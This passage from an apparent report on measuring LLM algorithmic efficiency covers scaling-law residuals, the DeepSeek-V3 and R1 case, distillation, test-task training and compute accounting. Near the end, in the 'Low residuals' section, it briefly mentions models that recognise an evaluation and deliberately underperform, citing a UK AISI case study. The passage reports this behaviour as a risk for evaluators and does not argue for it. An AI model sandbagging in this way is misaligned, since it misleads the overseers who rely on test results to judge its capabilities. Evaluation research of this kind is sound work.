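Measured efficiency can therefore improve even when nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, imagines a world that adopts transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. Comparing each new model with the old LSTM trend would show algorithmic progress every year, though the algorithm never changed. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar effect in mixture-of-experts transformers. As these grow, their measured efficiency rises by 63 percent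 a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. An assessor looking for a new breakthrough should therefore compare models with a recent method.

Scale also affects what a small experiment can show. In the first section's example, Cedar's developer saved a factor of 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The warning from Cedar is too mild if the saving grows with scale and too strong if it shrinks, and both happen. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate, so small tests could easily have missed them. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones.

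This also makes past rates a less reliable guide to future ones, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, though it describes the evidence for this as weak. If much past progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, a slowdown in compute growth would slow efficiency gains too.

### Better data counts as efficiency

In most of these estimates, "algorithms" covers everything that compute does not explain, including better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for most of the improvement, although he saw signs that new architectures and optimizers were starting to contribute more. Ho finds the argument plausible. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look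 different enough to explain so large a gain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the efficiency gains from newer data and newer model recipes in small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They paired public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

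Patel and Han expected a figure below the usual 3 times a year, because their runs were too small to benefit from many of the newer techniques. They also warn that careful data filtering may help small models most. Large models can learn from mediocre text as well, and a developer who filters too strictly has to train on the same text many times. The gains from better data measured in small runs could therefore shrink in frontier models, while gains from model design could grow.

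The choice of test matters for the same reason. Training on data that prepares a model for exams can raise its exam scores a lot but improves its loss on a fixed collection of text only a little. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress over the same period rose from 7.5 times to 11 times, possibly because some developers had concentrated on mathematics. A rate from one benchmark may be quite wrong for another, and none of these studies measures the rate for skills such as hacking or biology.

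### What to treat as normal

The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Evidence | Measure of capability | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | Models from 2012 to 2023 | Loss | About 3× (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Most capable models | Index of 38 benchmarks | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | Most efficient models | Index of 38 benchmarks | 9× (3 to 40) |
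| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | Index of 10 benchmarks | 16× or 60× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022 to 2025 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | New small runs, extrapolated | Loss | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | New small runs | 10 easy benchmarks | 1.57× |

Several estimates of efficiency improvement are close to 3-fold a year, but researchers disagree about whether the similarity is meaningful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every 9 months, and that the price of running open models at a fixed score fell about 3-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. It treats the similarity of these rates to the pre-training rate as support for a common baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similar rates have different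 causes. It attributes the pre-training rate mostly to the scaling up of transformers and the falling price of use mostly to distillation.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the older figures partly because it includes post-training. Developers publish too little data on post-training compute to support a proper estimate. Ho's guess is still a reasonable default for current models, as long as assessors use the whole interval. For catch-up, the evidence points to the upper half of the interval, so it would not be surprising for a small model to match the previous year's best model with a tenth of the compute.

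The uncertainty has large practical consequences. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold improvement a year. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could reproduce it with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years at 3-fold a year, two years at 10-fold, and less than fourteen months at 60-fold.

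## How can a scaling-law residual reveal a surprising efficiency gain?

Compute and release date both raise the score that an assessor should expect, so a fair test of whether a model is surprising has to allow for both. The residual does this by subtracting the expected score from the measured one:

**r = S − (a + k ln C + g t)**

S is the model's score on a capability index, C is its training compute in FLOP, and t is its release date, in years after some starting point. The part in brackets is the reference trend, where a sets the height of the trend, k is the gain in S from multiplying compute by e, and g is the gain in S from a year of better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 from families of Llama models, and g at 0.297 a year from the most capable models at each date.

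A residual in index units doesn't mean much to most people, but it is easy to convert into compute. Let M be the factor by which compute would have to grow for the trend to predict the score S. Then a + k ln(MC) + g t = S. Since ln(MC) is ln M + ln C, this simplifies to k ln M = r, and so

**M = e^(r/k)**

M is the compute-equivalent gain. Dividing r by g instead gives the residual in years of ordinary progress. Mertens and colleagues use the same conversion for their 809 models, but with base-10 logarithms and log-odds scores.

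### A worked example

Suppose the trend predicts a score of 2.00 for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and released at the start of 2025. A year later, a developer releases a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that scores 2.36. Using a tenth of the compute lowers the expected score by 0.387, and the extra year raises it by 0.297. The expected score is therefore 1.91, and the residual is 2.36 − 1.91 = 0.45.

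The compute-equivalent gain is e^(0.45/0.168), or about 15. A developer using the standard methods of the time would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model. In terms of time, the model is 0.45/0.297, or about 1.5 years, ahead of the trend.

Neither conversion is precise. The same residual corresponds to about 9 times the compute using the Llama 2 family's k and 43 times using Llama 3.1's. Ho and colleagues give a range for g of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which puts the model 0.9 to 4.5 years ahead.

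Without the date term, the residual also includes ordinary progress. In the example, the expected score drops to 1.61, the residual rises to 0.75, and the gain becomes 85-fold, which is the 15-fold surprise multiplied by the roughly 6-fold gain from a year of ordinary progress. The 85-fold figure is a good estimate of how much this developer's methods have improved since the start of 2025, but it is a bad measure of surprise, because even a completely average model released two years after the starting point would appear to have a 34-fold gain.

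Charts of score against compute usually don't account for when each model was released. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* plots two benchmarks this way and notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones. A typical model released at the same time would also have some of that lead.

### Ordinary models that look surprising

Models scatter around any trend, even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 0.2 units and the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, which moves the expected score by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.185 units. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.2² + 0.185²), or about 0.27. The residual of 0.45 is then only about 1.65 standard deviations above zero.

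With normally distributed errors, an ordinary model has about a 5 percent chance of landing that high by luck. An assessor who screened 40 ordinary models would expect two false alarms.

These inputs are debatable. Treating a factor of 3 as one standard deviation is cautious, because Epoch AI gives it as a 90 percent interval. Using it as a 90 percent interval halves the expected number of false alarms from two to one. But the assumed scatter of 0.2 may be too small. Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles converts to a standard deviation of about 0.24 units with k = 0.168.

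Requiring a larger residual would reduce false alarms, but the screen would then miss almost every real breakthrough. To have a 5 percent chance of any false alarm among the 40 models, the assessor would have to ignore residuals below about 0.82. A residual of that size is equivalent to 130 times the compute, or 2.8 years of progress.

Better information would reduce false alarms with fewer drawbacks. If developers disclosed their exact compute, scatter would be the only remaining source of error, and the expected number of false alarms would fall from two to about 0.5. A second model built with the same method also helps. If the two models' residuals average 0.45 and their errors are independent, the chance of a fluke falls to about 1 in 100.

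Detecting an acceleration across the whole field is no easier. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated data. When the rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. They suggest using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate, and a positive residual should be used the same way.

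### Choosing the reference models

The meaning of a residual depends on the models used to fit the trend. If most of them use compute inefficiently, a model of ordinary efficiency will look unusually efficient. The fit should also exclude the model under test, since including it would pull the trend line towards that model's score and shrink its residual.

An assessor can fit the trend to the best models at each level of compute instead of the average ones, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* warns against using the top scorer in each range of compute. The best of 100 models will usually beat the best of 10, even if all the developers use the same methods, and a single top scorer may have scored well because of leaked test questions. The paper instead fits a line at a high percentile, such as the 98th. About 2 percent of ordinary models should land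 above a 98th-percentile line, so the assessor knows roughly how many false alarms to expect.

Another choice is whether to give each developer its own baseline, as Mertens and colleagues do. Their residual shows whether a model is unusual for the company that made it, which helps in spotting a sudden change. But it hides a lasting advantage, because a developer whose models are all ten times as efficient as everyone else's would have an average residual of zero. The differences between developers are large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much.

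The size of the surprise also depends on how k and g are estimated. The most direct approach is to fit both together using all the models, which Ho and colleagues did as a check. This gave a g of 0.37 and an efficiency gain of 20-fold a year, compared with 6-fold from their main method. These figures imply a k of only about 0.12, which would raise the example's surprise from 15-fold to about 40-fold. But a joint fit can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of release date.

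Trends also become unreliable outside the compute range of the models used to fit them. If the true k is 0.12 and the assessor uses 0.168, the expected score for a model with 100 times the compute of the reference models is too high by 0.22 units. That error is half the residual in the example, and it would make a large new model appear below trend when it was on trend. Extending a line to lower compute can be even worse. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that, most models do little better than guessing, so a straight line extended to 10²² FLOP would predict scores well below chance.

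Extrapolating a trend over time can make one advance look like several. Ho and colleagues note that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and that every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Many of these models would have had positive residuals against the old trend. The surprise was real, but it came from one new idea that several developers adopted, so the residuals should not be counted as separate breakthroughs.

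### When the compute figure is a guess

Outsiders may have little evidence for their estimates of a closed model's compute. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a newspaper report that training cost under €20 million, took a chip rental price from a social media post, and assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of top speed. For GLM-4, the developer had published the amount of training text, but the parameter count of 200 billion was speculative. Epoch AI considers the resulting estimate accurate to within a factor of 10. An error that large moves the expected score by 0.39 units, nearly as much as the residual in the example.

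An overestimate of GPT-4.5's training compute may be hiding its efficiency. Mertens and colleagues' data use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes the model about 44 times less efficient than Llama 2 70B after allowing for developer and date. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, more than half of the gap between the two models on the log-odds scale would disappear. The main conclusions held when Mertens and colleagues removed the models with outside estimates, but that check doesn't show that the residual of any one such model is reliable.

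Errors in the reference set can bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose outsiders overestimate the compute of every closed model by a factor of 3 and use those models to fit the trend. The line will then be 0.185 units too low, and any open model with an accurate compute figure will look 3 times as efficient as it is. Collecting more closed models wouldn't help, because they all share the error. Random errors in the compute estimates also flatten the fitted line, which makes k too small and inflates every conversion into compute.

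Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to calculate a residual. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when a developer reveals almost nothing about a model. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then finds the compute that would explain the model's scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 models in January 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because this method assumes ordinary efficiency, the residual will be close to zero however efficient the model really is. Epoch AI therefore says to exclude these models from any analysis of scores against compute.

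### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-known efficiency surprise so far came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on January 20, 2025. V3 is a good test case because its compute is unusually well documented. DeepSeek (2024) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

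Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) found the figures plausible, though many people thought they were too low to be true. They imply that the chips ran at about 23 percent of top speed, below the usual range, so if anything the run used a lot of chip time for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip hours.

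The public took much more notice of R1 than of V3. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, and the headlines were about a model that cost $6 million. That figure covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $6 million is therefore not comparable to the billions that American companies spend in total.

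Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly on trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about 4-fold a year, so a model about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost 3 to 4 times less by then. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute, so a cost 8 times lower would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so the ratio of its cost to V3's was probably smaller than 8.

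This is the residual calculation in dollars instead of FLOP, with the date term included. The arithmetic is a little generous. Amodei also described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and at 4-fold a year that gap accounts for a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. With the factor of 2 for quality, the expected ratio is about 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual ratio was 5.4, which is within that range, so the conclusion holds. But it depends on the assumed rate. At the 1.68-fold a year that Amodei's team had estimated in 2020, V3 would have cost about half as much as expected.

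Amodei was not a neutral judge, because he headed a competitor and wrote an essay supporting stricter controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders also cannot easily check Sonnet's exact cost or the factor of 2 for quality. V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall in DeepSeek's own tests, but Amodei said Sonnet was still much better at real-world programming.

V3 looks more impressive when compared with models whose compute is published. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times as much. If the two models were equally capable, the difference in compute would be worth 0.41 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, and five months of ordinary progress would account for 0.12 of that. The remaining 0.29 units correspond to a 5.5-fold efficiency gain, or about a year of progress. This is a minimum, because DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every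 other open model. But if each model has a scatter of 0.2, the difference between them has a scatter of 0.28, so a gap of 0.29 is only about one standard deviation.

A single benchmark can give a much larger figure. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, and DeepSeek reported 59 percent for V3. If scores rise 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a model with V3's compute should have scored about 38 percent. The extra 21 points are equivalent to about 54 times the compute, and five months of ordinary progress would explain only a factor of about 2. Part of the gain probably came from training V3 on the outputs of an R1-type reasoning model, which would help with questions like these.

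So V3's residual depends on the reference set, since V3 was well ahead of the open models but roughly level with the closed ones, or slightly behind. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers. Epoch AI attributes V3's lead over Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute, to better methods. Yet Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, that lag is a residual of about −0.15 against the frontier. Outsiders couldn't have calculated this residual, because the American companies hadn't published their compute, and Epoch AI had inferred some of its compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the models' scores.

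This suggests that much of the public's surprise came from leaving out the date term. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who hadn't been following the field had missed many earlier steps in a continuing fall in costs. Someone who still thought of GPT-4 as the standard would have credited DeepSeek with everything the industry had learned since.

R1 is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first phase and cost about $1 million overall. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, an apparent tenfold advantage for R1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. It also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. R1 was nearly 30 times cheaper to use than o1, but Epoch AI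 attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

o1, released a few months earlier, was the bigger surprise. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 at its high setting is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which came out earlier the same year. If o1 was GPT-4o with a little extra training, OpenAI made about 1.7 years of ordinary progress in well under a year, although some of the gain came from o1's long reasoning before answering. Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1 and expected several companies to do the same, because small amounts of this kind of training still brought large gains.

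V3 was the model an assessor needed to notice. Amodei called it the real innovation and said that Anthropic had noticed it when it came out. DeepSeek published V3's parameter count, training token count and test scores in December, so anyone could have calculated its residual against the open models about a month before Nvidia's shares fell.

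## What else can make a model look unusually efficient?

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than expected on GPQA Diamond partly because its developer had trained it on another model's outputs. A model can also have a high residual without a better training method if the developer left compute out of the count, prepared the model for the test, added tools after training, or let the model reason for much longer than the models it is compared with. The cause matters for forecasting because a developer can probably build a much stronger model by spending more if it has a better training method, but not if it only prepared its model for the test.

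### Distillation hides the teacher's compute

In distillation, a "student" model may learn from the text of a stronger "teacher" model, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute: training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. A student's published FLOP count usually covers only the student's own training.

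Leaving out some of the compute used to create a model can make it look much more efficient. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) estimates that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters takes over 2,000 times less compute than training an ordinary model of that size. The ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper counts 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the distilled model, which covers running a DeepSeek teacher over some 600 million tokens and training the student on the results. But DeepSeek made that student by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, so the comparison leaves out the compute used to train both the base model and the teacher.

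Wani and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 30.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 49 percent. If scores rise by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the 18.6-point gain is worth about 35 times the compute. The apparent efficiency gain then depends on what the assessor counts:

| Compute counted for the distilled model | Total FLOP | Apparent efficiency gain over Llama 3.1 8B |
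|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 32,000× |
| Distillation and the Llama base model | 7.5 × 10²³ | 35× |
| Distillation, the base model and R1's training | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6× |

These figures are rough, since the 12-point slope is unreliable below 10²⁴ FLOP and the distilled model also reasons at length before answering, but all three counts are still useful. Anyone can download both Llama and R1, so a newcomer could make the distilled model with 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 600 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That is the right figure for judging who could obtain the capability, but not for judging whether anyone has found a better way to create it, which requires the last row.

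Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested whether distillation saves compute once the teacher is on the bill. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. In simplified form, their full cost is

**C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T**

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they were trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, generate the teacher's outputs and train the teacher. When teacher training was included, the best student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute. The compute used to run the teacher can be enough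 to cancel the savings. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation was less compute-efficient than ordinary training in two of three set-ups, even without counting the teacher's training.

If Cedar, the small above-trend model in the first section, owes its score to distillation, ten times the compute probably won't make it as strong as Oak unless a teacher about that strong already exists. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly distinguish the capabilities that Chinese developers produce themselves from those they derive from American models. The derived capabilities might stop growing if American companies slowed down.

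Analysts disagree about how much of recent models' efficiency comes from distillation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts don't think this fully explains the companies' efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by far more on narrow ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model kept most of R1's score on the MATH benchmark (84 percent against 97) but less than half of its score on GPQA (34 against 72). Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation's contribution is shrinking, because it mostly supplies examples for an early stage of post-training and developers now get more of the final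 performance from the reinforcement learning that follows.

An assessor can correct for distillation by calculating the residual twice, with and without the teacher's compute. Excluding distilled models from the reference trend also helps, as Ho and colleagues did in their main analysis. But developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so neither correction is complete.

### Training on the test task

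A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions similar to those in the test, even if no test questions leak into the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, and developers may do it unintentionally, for example by choosing the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results.

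They collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted

**A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r**

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, in effect a residual for a whole generation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

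Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU, they fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 mathematics problems. This took very little compute compared with pre-training. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained a lot from the preparation and the newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been prepared in a similar way.

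The team checked this explanation by creating the gap on purpose. They fine-tuned older models on the test tasks, and the fine-tuned versions beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both versions further preparation removed the leads. The team also examined two tests on which newer models had no advantage, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. A model's answer on these tests is normally the option it considers the most likely continuation of the question. When the team rewrote the questions so that the model saw all four options and had to pick a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. This lead came from being better at multiple choice rather than from having memorized the tests.

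This is a serious problem for compute-relative tracking. The adjustment cut the measured improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute to about a sixth. This doesn't show that all efficiency gains are illusory, because the study covers only base models of up to 70 billion parameters, and loss on ordinary text has also improved. But a residual based on one or two popular benchmarks could come almost entirely from training for those benchmarks.

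Even mildly targeting training data at benchmarks can look like a real advance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used more than 500 training runs to test a way of choosing web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The method used only the benchmarks' practice questions, and the researchers removed text that overlapped with the actual test questions. Even so, matching its results took 2.1 times as much compute with a strong existing filter and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered text. The resulting models were worse at other tasks. When the researchers instead targeted 39 unrelated benchmarks, the models stayed competitive on the original ten, so a varied target seems to build more general skills. An assessor can account for targeting by including tests that the developer is unlikely to have prepared for.

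Equal preparation is the more direct correction, but it requires access to the model's weights and suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 percent depending on which practice questions they used. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model practises on it, then on the test questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the base model by an average of 27 points before this preparation, but the lead almost vanished afterwards. A version distilled from R1 still kept an advantage, which suggests distillation taught it more than the format of the test.

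### Additions after training

Developers and users can also improve a finished model with tools, better prompts or a little fine-tuning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to express these improvements as compute-equivalent gains.

Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
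|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the best-rated | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |
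| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

The Toolformer estimate shows how the method works. Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Many of the other estimates are also minimums. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that a fivefold gain on one test is usually worth less than five times the training compute, because extra training improves almost every ability, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. They didn't know how the gains would combine or change with scale.

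The specific techniques are now dated, and many are standard, so a reference trend fitted to recent models already includes some of their benefit. Later work supports the general finding. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and describes Anthropic's Claude Code, which connects a model to outside tools and databases, as far more capable at programming than the model alone. However, Wang and Heckel's results suggest that other post-training gains come partly from familiarity with the test.

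To judge the training method, an assessor should test every model, including those behind the reference trend, with the same tools and prompts. An assessment of danger should use the best tools and prompts available, because an attacker would. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer for this reason, in which protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous.

### Long reasoning in place of training

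Reasoning models move some of the spending from training to use. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 on its high setting shows how much this can change:

| | GPT-4o | o1 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute on the additional training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond, 10 percent more compute should add about half a point. o1 actually scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, the gain expected from about 260 times the compute. On Ho and colleagues' broader scale, the 0.51-unit gap between the two models corresponds to only about 21 times the compute, so the estimate depends on the choice of test here too.

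A single FLOP total for both kinds of training is misleading because reasoning training improved capability far more per FLOP than pre-training did. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have had a negligible effect. The total also omits the compute that o1 uses to answer. The 260-fold gain therefore comes partly from a real advance in training and partly from using compute when answering instead of during training.

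An assessor can separate the two by comparing models at a matched inference budget. The budget should be in FLOP rather than tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 10 billion parameters can write 20,000 tokens for the same amount. The budget has to cover all the compute used to produce the answer, including reading the question, generating discarded attempts, and running any second model that picks the best attempt.

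Models that don't naturally reason at length can still use a large inference budget, for example by answering many times and submitting the most common answer. The assessor tests each model at several budgets, plots its score against inference FLOP, and compares the models at the same budget. The assessor also needs to refit the reference trend at that budget. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of distilled reasoning, counts training and inference FLOP separately and fits a curve that levels off as FLOP increase, which allows estimates between the tested points.

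If o1 kept a large lead over GPT-4o when both had the same budget, that would be evidence of better training. If the lead disappeared at small budgets, most of it would come from o1's ability to use long reasoning. That ability is also a product of training and could be dangerous, so a matched comparison helps explain a residual but doesn't justify dismissing it. The relevant budget for assessing danger is the one an attacker could obtain.

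### What to count as training compute

Several of these problems come down to bookkeeping. If an assessor leaves the same proportion of compute out of every model's total, the trend line shifts and the residuals don't change. Trouble starts when the omissions differ between models. The average k of 0.168 gives the size of the error:

| Omitted compute | Example | Factor by which the total is too low | Error in the expected score |
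|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | R1 distilled into Llama 3.1 8B | 900 | 1.14 |
| Teacher's training | R1 distilled into Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 0.31 |
| Experiments and discarded runs | OpenAI in 2024 (by spending) | 10 | 0.39 |
| Synthetic data | Microsoft's phi-4 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.2 | 0.03 |

Leaving out the base model's compute is by far the worst mistake, causing an error larger than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. A fine-tuned model's compute total should therefore always include its base model. When adding up what a company has spent, however, Epoch AI counts a base model once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

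Experiments and discarded runs are harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. Nobody can assign most of the other research compute to a particular model, and reference models' totals leave it out too, so excluding it from residuals is sensible. But it belongs in any estimate of what a newcomer would need to spend to find the method independently.

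Synthetic data is training text written by another model. According to Epoch AI, generating it for phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, but Epoch's database leaves such compute out. It is sometimes hard to define what counts as synthetic data. For example, the developer of Kimi K2 used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and developers also use models to filter and improve existing text. The compute for training reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, usually isn't counted either.

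Compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted differently from compute for pre-training. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts 2N operations for each token a model generates during training, where N is the number of parameters, plus the usual 6N for each token it trains on. Repeated tokens count every time, so if the model attempts a question 16 times, the question's tokens count 16 times. The training in that study used no reference model, so each token of an attempt takes about 8N operations instead of 10N. In R1-Zero, reinforcement learning added only about a fifth to the base model's compute, but if it used as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would cause an error of 0.12 units.

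### Low residuals

A model that scores below the trend may be inefficient, as Epoch AI suspects of Grok 3 and Grok 4, or it may be stronger than the test indicates. The old Pythia models did no better than chance at any size until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared them for the test, after which they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Wang and Heckel found that models scored poorly on a test of clinical diagnosis until they had practised its format, after which their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors.

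A model might also recognize a test and underperform on purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if models notice they are being evaluated and act on it, the results could be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use. The institute compares test scenarios with records of real deployments to find out whether models recognize a test from the task itself or from the artificial setting.

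If a model took a lot of compute to train and scores well below the trend, the assessor should test it again with task practice, better tools and a larger inference budget before concluding that it is weak. Its high training compute is a reason to suspect that it can do more.

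## What do benchmarks adjusted for size, cost or energy measure?

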